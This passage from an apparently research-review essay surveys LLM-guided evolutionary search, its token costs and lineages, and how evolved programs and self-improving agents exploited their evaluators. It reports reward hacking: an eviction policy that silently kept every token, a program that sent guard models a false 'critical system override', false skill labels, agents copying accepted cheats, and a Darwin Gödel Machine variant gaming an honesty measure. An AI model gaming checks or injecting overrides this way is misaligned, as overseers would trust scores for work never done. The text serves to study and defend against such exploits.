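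Selection can also pick the wrong candidate when scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for "scaffolds", which combine several model calls to answer a maths question. Some of the winning scaffolds had scored well in the search by luck. On a new set of questions, the winners lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, while a hand-made scaffold that takes a majority vote lost about five.

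### The cost in tokens

An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and often several others, so it uses more tokens than a prompt that only describes the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, using the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini across three evolutionary methods and five tasks. Each new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. Studies that allow evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs therefore give evolution about six times as many tokens.

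The table shows evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score when both use the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods. Oved and colleagues first removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
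| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Sending data between cloud sites cheaply | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The exceptions were all on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30%. The value of selection therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and selection contributes more when the model rarely writes a good program at the first attempt.

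These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the tokens in the evolutionary logs. By then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution's scores were still rising.

A small percentage improvement can be a large achievement. AlphaEvolve's celebrated result in packing 26 circles raised the sum of their radii from 2.634 to 2.63586, or by 0.07%. On this kind of problem, a record is 4% better than an ordinary attempt. Yet with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 by independent sampling alone.

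### Keeping the best program

Evolution does better in studies that reduce it to one rule: keep the best program so far and ask for edits to it. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models a fixed number of calls and varied how many rounds the calls were divided into. A single round is independent sampling. With 128 calls, the best division beat a single round by 0.12 on circle packing, on a scale where the best published result is 1, and by 0.10 on a problem about the distances between points. These figures somewhat overstate evolution's advantage because the best division was chosen afterwards, and the advantage shrank to 0.016 in one case where the scores had nearly reached their ceiling.

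Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used the same rule with 512 edits per round. On circle packing, their method beat every earlier published result, including AlphaEvolve's, after 14 rounds, or 7,168 programs, using a model with only 20 billion weights. Making the same number of edits to the original program, without carrying any improvement forward, did worse. But on a problem about sums and differences of sets, the two methods did about equally well.

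Beck and colleagues then added methods that larger systems use to keep a population varied, such as separate subpopulations, several parents in one prompt, and parents chosen for being unusual. None helped significantly, and most lowered the score.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached a similar result. It tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million candidates. No procedure was reliably better than editing the best program so far. The full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve with islands and a MAP-Elites grid, ranked last. The simple procedure also selects, since it keeps the best program, so the study is evidence against the added complexity rather than against selection itself.

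Selection among whole searches helped. Gupta and colleagues simulated starting 12 searches of different kinds and stopping the weaker ones at three checkpoints until only one remained. This reached an average of 85.75% of the target score, compared with 84.35% for spending the same budget on five complete runs of the simple procedure.

There is also some evidence that the machinery helps. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) combined islands, a MAP-Elites grid and evolving prompts in *CODEEVOLVE*. Their system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same model and budget, which they attribute to how its parts work together. But all three systems are elaborate, so the result doesn't show whether CodeEvolve would beat the one-rule search.

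### Inside 121 runs

Final scores show little about how a search reached them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs came from four systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which also changes its own search strategy during a run. Five language models wrote the edits. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical and ten came from AtCoder programming contests. The dataset contains 10,672 programs with their parents, prompts and scores.

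The lineages were short. In the median run, the best program was six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so most of them were not ancestors of the best program.

In the median run, about 30% of the lines added by edits had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. One search deleted a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992, restored it four steps later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The share of code restored exactly may be lower, because a looser definition in an appendix also counts lines that came back with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing.

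Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits into nine types. The most common was tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size without changing the algorithm. Edits that replaced part of the algorithm had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score, and edits that made the code more efficient had about 1.6 times, but both types were much rarer than tuning. Edits that added an outside library appeared even more useful, but this was the only label that failed a check against a person's judgement.

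To see how much of the tuning needed evolution, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials. With 24 trials per program, it improved 22 of the 36. For 15 programs, they compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole evolutionary run, and tuning matched or beat evolution in 13 cases. One run on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521 after 100 steps, whereas tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886. On mathematical tasks, then, the later steps of evolution often did work that Bayesian optimisation could do with much less computation.

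In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and the median program scored 76% as high. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. This is generous, since a program with 76% of the new record could easily be worse than its parent. The prompt also contained the parent, so it already included whatever earlier selection had achieved.

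Some gains did not carry over to tests outside the search. AtCoder scores contest programs on private tests that are not available during the search. In 9 of 30 cases, the program with the best public score did worse on the private tests than the starting program. On one problem, OpenEvolve's top public scorer gained 1,606 rating points in private testing, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

### What short lineages leave room for

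These programs packed circles and planned moves in contest puzzles, and Pelleriti and colleagues did not look for dispositions in them. But if the programs were agents, the length of a lineage would limit what selection could produce.

An acquisitive disposition would need code that finds resources, obtains them and keeps them for later. If the language model writes most of that code in a single edit, the disposition comes from the model, and selection only keeps or discards it. Otherwise the code has to accumulate in pieces, and each piece must either raise the score or survive by luck. Four to six edits allow little accumulation, especially when many of them only change numbers or restore old lines.

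By a rough calculation, if a run of about 100 candidates keeps the best of 17 at each of the six changes, selection can make a particular sequence of edits at most 17⁶, or about 24 million, times as likely as keeping a random child each time would. This strongly favours edits that raise the score at every step. If the score rewards grabbing resources, even a short lineage would therefore be enough to spread that habit, provided the model sometimes writes it.

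In short runs, the character of the resulting program should depend more on the model that writes the edits than on selection. The dataset has a little direct evidence for this. On the same contest problem, 44% of the lines changed by a Gemini Flash model only brought back an earlier line with new numbers, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For a DeepSeek model, the share was 20% when it wrote edits and 2% when it rewrote the whole program. Coding habits are very different from acquisitiveness, but these differences show that the model and its instructions affected the programs in ways that selection on the same task did not remove. A model inclined to write acquisitive code would be a problem even with little selection.

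The lineages may also be deeper than they look. Pelleriti and colleagues counted only parents. Many systems also put other successful programs in the prompt, so an idea can pass from one branch to another without appearing in the family tree.

Longer runs give selection more room to contribute. AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication was 15 mutations from its starting point, and Xing and colleagues mention a system, ThetaEvolve, that processes 204,800 candidates in a single run. But more steps do not always produce greater improvement. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of runs and their length, up to 40 runs of 200 steps. On the task of scheduling requests to language models, EvoX got its best result with runs of 60 steps and OpenEvolve with runs of 171.

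Larger populations matter less than longer lineages in this calculation. Doubling the number of candidates at every step doubles the possible push per step, so the total possible push over six steps grows 64-fold. Keeping 17 candidates per step and adding six more steps multiplies the total by about 24 million. A large population can still matter because it gives the model more chances to write something rare.

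The argument is weakest when a search also trains the model. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues trained the model on the edits that had produced successful walking robots. Beck and colleagues describe two recent systems that train the model during the search. EvoTune updates the model by reinforcement learning on the programs that evolution finds, and TTT-Discover trains the model on its experience of the problem.

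They also tried a version themselves, in which they made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored the programs each copy wrote, and moved the model's weights towards the copies that did well. On circle packing, the average program improved but the best one got worse. The training failed as a way to find records, but it did change what the model usually wrote.

When a system also trains the model that writes the programs, each program can have only a few ancestors while the model goes through thousands of updates. A tendency that slightly raised scores on many problems could build up in the model's weights and carry over into the next search.

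## Evolved programs that exploit their evaluators

A score is only a stand-in for what people want from a program. If a program gets a high score without doing the job, selection favours it just as it would a real improvement.

Evolved programs exploited their evaluators long before language models wrote the edits. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many examples, including a 2001 experiment with self-copying programs. The researchers who ran that experiment tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved programs that recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying until the test was over. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from across machine learning, most of them new accounts from the researchers involved.

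### An eviction policy that evicted nothing

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each word it writes. With a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache to save memory.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved cache eviction policies with OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. The evaluator used each policy to shrink the cache, then tested the model on RULER, a benchmark in which many tasks require finding information hidden in a long text.

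In the final comparison, the policies had to drop 88% of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache, and the best standard policy reached 70.6. Two evolved policies appeared to score 95.6, but they had kept every token. The researchers discovered this when they checked which tokens the policies kept, because the scores were suspiciously high.

The cause was an edit that removed [-k:], a short piece of code that keeps only the last k positions in a list. Suppose five tokens have importance scores of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 2, and the cache has room for two. The policy arranges the positions so that the two best come last, for example as 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, and [-k:] then keeps only those two. Without it, the function returned all five positions, the rest of the program kept every token, and the evaluator did not count how many were kept.

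After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing piece, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best legitimate policy in the project's comparison scored 84.6, which was 11 points lower than the score reached with the exploit. The 27.0 may be a side effect of the exploit. When a policy keeps every token, the way it ranks them doesn't affect its score, so selection no longer removes edits that make the ranking worse.

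For a later run of 1,500 steps, the researchers put the function that selects tokens outside the block that the search was supposed to edit. At step 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 with 83% of the tokens dropped, half a point below the project's best policy. At step 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. An edit had again removed the same piece of code, this time from the part meant to stay fixed. The markers around the editable block were only comments, which OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention to the model and the code that applied the edits didn't enforce.

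The exploit did not require a plan. A mid-sized open model with its reasoning switched off wrote the edits in that run, and leaving out a few characters is an ordinary mistake. Most mistakes lower a program's score and disappear, but this one raised the score, so the search kept it and lost the program that did not exploit the evaluator.

### Checks with gaps

When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, they met what they call a "cheating phenomenon". They trace some of it to conditions that should hold everywhere but that the evaluator checks only at certain points. Suppose a function must be positive for every x, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

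Other AlphaEvolve users have had similar trouble. Bäuerle and colleagues report that one program created a new type of list with its own definition of length. They added an agent that checks each evaluator for known weaknesses before a run. The agent caught many weaknesses, but exploits were still common during the search. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project in algebraic geometry, some apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or faulty scoring. Redesigning the set-up until it matched the mathematical goal took more time than anything else.

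An evaluator that relies on a language model has further weaknesses. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only about door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that chose the questions, and three cheap language models played the guards. The program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

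Within minutes the search found a logically perfect strategy, which should have won $110 every time. It won $83 on average, because the cheap models often misunderstood questions about how they would answer other questions. Later programs asked in different ways:

| How the program asked | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| A question about how the guard would answer another question | $83 |
| The same idea in other words | $93–94 |
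| A request for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error, with an order to tell the truth | $103 |
| A false "critical system override" that cancels the guard's rules | $110 |

The winning program no longer solved the puzzle and instead overrode the instructions of the models that played the guards. The exploit was deliberate. The model proposing the edits wrote that the guards were language models and that its new approach was to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". A frozen model can therefore produce deliberate exploits, which selection treats the same as accidental ones.

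### Puzzles with false labels

Language models can also mislead one another without any attack. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a 2024 system that generates programming puzzles and keeps them in a MAP-Elites archive. The archive has a cell for each combination of ten programming skills, and ACES tries to fill as many cells as possible. One model receives a target combination and writes a puzzle with a solution. After ACES confirms that the solution works, a second model reads the code and labels the skills it requires. These labels determine the puzzle's cell.

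In one experiment the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began to put a comment at the top of its code listing skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as tree traversal or string manipulation, when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model included these skills in its labels. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to have produced a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

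MAP-Elites makes this exploit especially easy to spread, because a new false label is enough to put a puzzle in an empty cell, where it has no competition. The first model's prompt named the skills it was supposed to use, so a comment repeating them may have been a failed attempt to follow instructions. This explanation is simpler than that of Dharna and colleagues, who describe the comments as lies. ACES fixed the problem by removing the comments before the second model saw the code.

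Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem. It evolved prompts meant to make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and used a classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Some prompts were so strange that they also confused the classifier, which marked safe answers as unsafe. These prompts filled the archive until the researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers with one another.

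### Loopholes in laws

Laws can have loopholes for much the same reason as evaluators. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated environments in which a language model proposes strategies under a set of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, but removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. In one environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air ticket. A possible loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leave the airport at the connection. They prompted the model to aim for high scores, and the prompts never mentioned loopholes.

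The researchers compared reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, with independent sampling and with an evolutionary method based on EvoPrompt, which left the weights frozen. Each method could generate the same number of strategies.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Evolution | 53.4% | 78.7% |
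| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Evolution and sampling without selection each found more than half of the loopholes. The model's existing knowledge of these regulations was apparently enough for it to find many loopholes without building on earlier attempts. On 20 synthetic sets of rules, evolution did better than sampling (52.4% against 44.2%) and about as well as reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues rewrote those rules as laws of fictional worlds, evolution beat reinforcement learning by seven points but was one point behind sampling.

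The evolved strategies were also less practical. On the real regulations, a language model judge rated their feasibility at 1.9 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.8 for strategies from reinforcement learning. The evolved strategies scored higher for severity, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to strategies that relied on invented institutional details. The loopholes found by evolution also failed sooner as new rules accumulated. In these tests, selection with a frozen model was less effective at finding usable loopholes than training the model.

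### How one exploit fills a population

Exploits usually begin with a single program. Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token cost and also checked whether the best program from each run performed its intended task. The figures below are for GPT-5 mini.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
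| Sending data between cloud sites | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud sites | A plan that misreported its cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | Nothing of this kind | 0 of 120 |
| The Heilbronn problem | Nothing of this kind | 0 of 120 |

An exploit with a high score first spreads by being chosen more often as a parent. On the transaction task, the exploit scored 21,277, while programs that scheduled everything reached about 4,400. Suppose one program in a population of 40 has the exploit, the others all score 4,400, parents are selected in proportion to score, and every child keeps its parent's exploit. By the same arithmetic as for the bit strings, the expected number of programs with the exploit is about 4 after one generation, 15 after two, 30 after three and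 37 after four. In the worst real run, Oved and colleagues found the same exploit in all 69 of the highest-scoring distinct programs.

An exploit can also spread through the prompt. When a model edits a legitimate program, the other examples in its prompt may include an exploit with a much higher score, and the model may use the same method in the child program.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence for this second route without selection. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, none of which left copies. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

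When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, they could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, labeled by whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share that cheated from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

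The label mattered, but rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. The record contained working code for a test that couldn't be passed without cheating. If the same happens in evolutionary searches, removing an exploit from the pool of parents may not prevent its reuse while later prompts still show it as a failed attempt.

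Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure to cheating does not always spread it.

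The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, but most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. All the experiments involved programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An evolutionary search could be more vulnerable than these teams if its prompt asks for a higher score without forbidding exploits.

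### A second agent checks the code

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tried to stop exploits from spreading to later programs. In their system, Vesper, coding agents that can read files and run programs make the edits. After the evaluator scores a program, another agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper excludes the programs this agent flags from the pool of parents.

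Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles in a square, with two runs of 40 million tokens each for every row and setting. In some runs, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

| Model making the edits | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
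| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the check, some of the stronger model's programs received scores above ten billion. The check kept such programs from winning, but it didn't improve the best valid program in any row of the results table. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check helped the stronger model, although their table shows one tie and one loss. Checking also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

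The unchecked runs still found excellent packings, so an exploit does not always ruin the rest of a search. Vesper keeps its population on separate islands and chooses 30% of parents from the lower-scoring programs, which may have protected some lineages without exploits. On this task, discarding any score above 3 was enough to find the best valid program. Reading the code matters more when an exploit's score looks plausible, as the eviction policies' score of 95.6 nearly did.

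Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. However, they compared only two models, and the weaker one was also the checker in every run. Less capable models can produce exploits too, as the eviction policies show. The higher exploit rate with the database resembles Vaid's finding about shared records, but the cause is unclear because Vesper was supposed to store only programs that had passed the check.

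It is often better to change the evaluator or limit the edits. In Oved and colleagues' study, the evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem checked the program's output directly, and no exploit won any of the 240 runs on those problems. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator count the retained tokens and treat a program as invalid if it kept the wrong number, however good its answers were. In *Progress over Points* (2025), the search evolved programs to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and some changed the scientific logic of the task. The evaluator now substitutes its own error measure and data whenever it runs a program.

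*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends small edits because letting the model rewrite whole files made exploits more frequent and harder to spot. One of its evolved programs was supposed to spread work evenly among the "experts", specialised parts of a large language model. The program scored very well on balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

### Hoarding because it pays

The eviction policies' use of extra memory does not count as an acquisitive disposition, though it can look greedy. They kept all the tokens when the limit was 12%, which took more than eight times their share of memory, but doing so raised the score a great deal. Like FunSearch's priority functions, an eviction policy also keeps no information between uses, and it does nothing else with the memory it fills.

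Other programs exploited their evaluators by doing less work or using fewer resources. The transaction scheduler did only 1% of its work, and the load balancer dropped nearly all of its experts. A general tendency to acquire resources can't explain these exploits. Each program did something that its evaluator rewarded and failed to rule out.

If anything persisted in these cases, it was the pressure from the search. When Poudel and colleagues moved the selecting function out of the editable block, the search found another route to the same exploit. No single program had tried both routes, although from outside the result resembles a system that finds a new way to its goal when the first is blocked. The search kept producing variants and selecting those with higher scores. Once an evaluator counts the tokens, keeping all of them does not raise a program's score.

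The guard puzzle is less clear-cut because a model described the attack before writing it. The frozen model did this planning while trying to raise a score, as instructed in its prompt. The evolved program contained only the questions to send and the rule for choosing a door.

Cheating by evolved programs is therefore not evidence that they have acquisitive dispositions, but it does show that selection can spread resource hoarding when hoarding raises a program's score. The same would apply to agents, programs that can act over many steps. Suppose an evaluator measures only how quickly agents finish their work, and they can rent extra computers without lowering their score. Agents that rent more computers will tend to leave more descendants, whether or not the work requires them. Only trials on unrelated tasks where extra computers are useless could show whether renting them had become a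 disposition.

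## Loops that evolve agents

Researchers have begun to evolve agents that could take such a test. Pelleriti and colleagues call a system like AlphaEvolve an "evolutionary coding agent", but the candidates it evolves are ordinary programs. A newer kind of search evolves candidates that themselves observe and act.

### A program that lands a spacecraft

The simplest evolved agents are control programs, which read the state of a machine and choose its next action. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved one for LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a small spacecraft has to land on a marked pad. At each step the program receives eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt, and either fires the left, right or main engine or does nothing. It earns 100 to 140 points for landing, loses 100 for crashing, and also loses points for burning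 fuel.

GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the programs, and each program's score was its average over ten flights. The best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases. Above a height of 0.6, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0. Between 0.2 and 0.6 the limit is 0.5, and near the ground it is 0.2. Suppose the craft is at height 0.4, falling at 0.3, a little to the right of the pad and drifting further right. Its speed is below the 0.5 limit, so the program fires the right engine to push it back.

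This program landed successfully on 70% of its flights. A neural network trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, landed successfully on 60% after about the same number of simulated steps, though its average reward was higher (214 against 144). If the success rates also come from ten flights each, the difference is a single landing. Changing the information in the prompt made a larger difference. With about 45 calls to the model, prompts that described how earlier flights had failed led to a 40% success rate, compared with 22% for prompts in the style of FunSearch.

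The lander program is an agent, but it resembles a thermostat more than a planner. In the published excerpt, each choice depends only on the current eight numbers. If the main engine broke, the program would keep sending the command to fire it. The program has no memory to store an aim, and its thresholds mean nothing outside the simulation. The only resource it can use is fuel, and using it lowers the score.

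### Agents written by another agent

Unlike a list of thresholds, a language model can plan. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a scaffold, the code that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how often it is called. Evolution can change the scaffold without changing the model.

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a "meta agent" run on GPT-4 designs other agents. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes an idea for a new one and writes it as a Python function. It checks twice that the idea is new and gets up to five chances to fix errors. The finished agent is added to the archive with its score. The meta agent chooses which earlier designs to build on, without a formula for selecting parents.

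The search found agents that beat the best hand-designed ones within 25 to 30 rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the improvement came from the scaffolds. Scores rose from 65.8 to 79.4 on a reading test and from 39.0% to 53.4% on a maths test. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only three points, about the size of the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the knowledge to answer those questions and that no scaffold could supply it.

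The search also combined ideas from different rounds. The best agent for a set of grid puzzles used feedback from several simulated experts, who criticised each answer. Its three main components had appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, but had not scored highly then. When the team moved the top puzzle agents from GPT-3.5 to a Claude Sonnet model, the best of them solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent.

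These agents answered one question at a time and had no continuing environment in which to gather anything. The meta agent that invented them stayed the same throughout the search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. A system built on a language model cannot produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests and had each agent produce its own successors.

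The search started from a single coding agent, which consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and an editor that could only overwrite whole files. In each round, another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the chosen parent had failed and proposed a general improvement, phrased like a request to a software engineer. The parent then carried out the request on its own code, which produced the child.

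Every child first attempted ten programming tasks. Those that could still edit code, about half (51.3%) in the main run, entered the archive however low their scores. They also attempted 50 more tasks, and the strongest attempted another 140.

The rule for choosing parents combines an agent's score with the number of working children it already has:

w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

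Here α_i is the share of tasks that agent i solves and n_i is its number of working children. The chance of selection is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. An invented archive of three agents shows the effect:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6% |

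B is the most likely to be chosen as the parent, even though A scores higher, because no new agents have been built from B yet. C still has a small chance of being chosen, in case its design leads to better agents.

Having many working children makes an agent here less likely to be chosen again, whereas in nature an organism with many offspring spreads its traits. Agents also never lose their places in the archive, so they do not compete to survive. The requirement that a child can still edit code is closer to natural selection, because it excludes agents that cannot reproduce, but it gives no advantage to an agent that guards its own files or resists deletion.

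### Gains, ablations and cost

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents had better editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

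The o1 model saw the hidden tests when it wrote its proposals, so it could have included the answers in them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, about twice the starting agent's score. Changing the model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original solved 19.0%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the original when both ran on a Claude model.

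Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a subset of the benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the original agent did all the rewriting and SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 of the 30 points, so most of the gain did not depend on self-modification. The third row is harder to reconcile with the search for programs, where Gupta and colleagues found nothing reliably better than editing the best candidate. An agent's score may predict its descendants' performance less well than a program's score does, or the difference may partly be luck. The repeated runs that Zhang and colleagues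 report are of the full system on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% over three runs.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost around $10,000 each. Some of the full system's lead may therefore come from the extra spending.

In a side experiment, one variant got a perfect score by gaming a measure of honesty. Zhang and colleagues otherwise report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, based on monitoring the agents and their code changes. They describe no test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents also worked in sandboxes with time limits, so there was little for them to acquire.

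### Choosing parents by their descendants

Several projects have changed how such a search works. SICA, published at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets its highest-scoring agent make the next change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem instead of between generations.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned whether agents that code well necessarily produce descendants that code well. They compared agents' scores with the best results their descendants later reached. In runs on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

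Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, which means the agent together with all its descendants:

estimated promise = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks, but its two children solve 5 and 4. Its clade, which is the agent and its descendants, has then solved 21 of 60, or 35%. Agent Y solves only 8 of 20, but its children solve 11 and 12, so its clade reaches 52%. The search will usually choose Y as the next parent, but the choice is partly random so that agents with few test results also get a chance. The estimated success rate of a clade had a correlation of 0.78 with later success.

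All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks. SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The last two results differ by only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine clearly used less computing time, 517 processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5-mini. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, roughly matching the 39.6% that a leading human-designed agent scored with the same model.

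Judging a parent by its descendants makes the search a little more like biological evolution, where fitness depends on offspring. A change that didn't improve an agent's own score could spread if it helped later generations, for example by giving them clearer code. But the descendants are still scored on fixing software, and having more of them doesn't raise the parent's rating unless they solve a larger share of their tasks.

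### Evolving the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 reads the logs and proposes a change, a step that people designed and the search could not alter. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step part of the evolving program too. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read the earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining.

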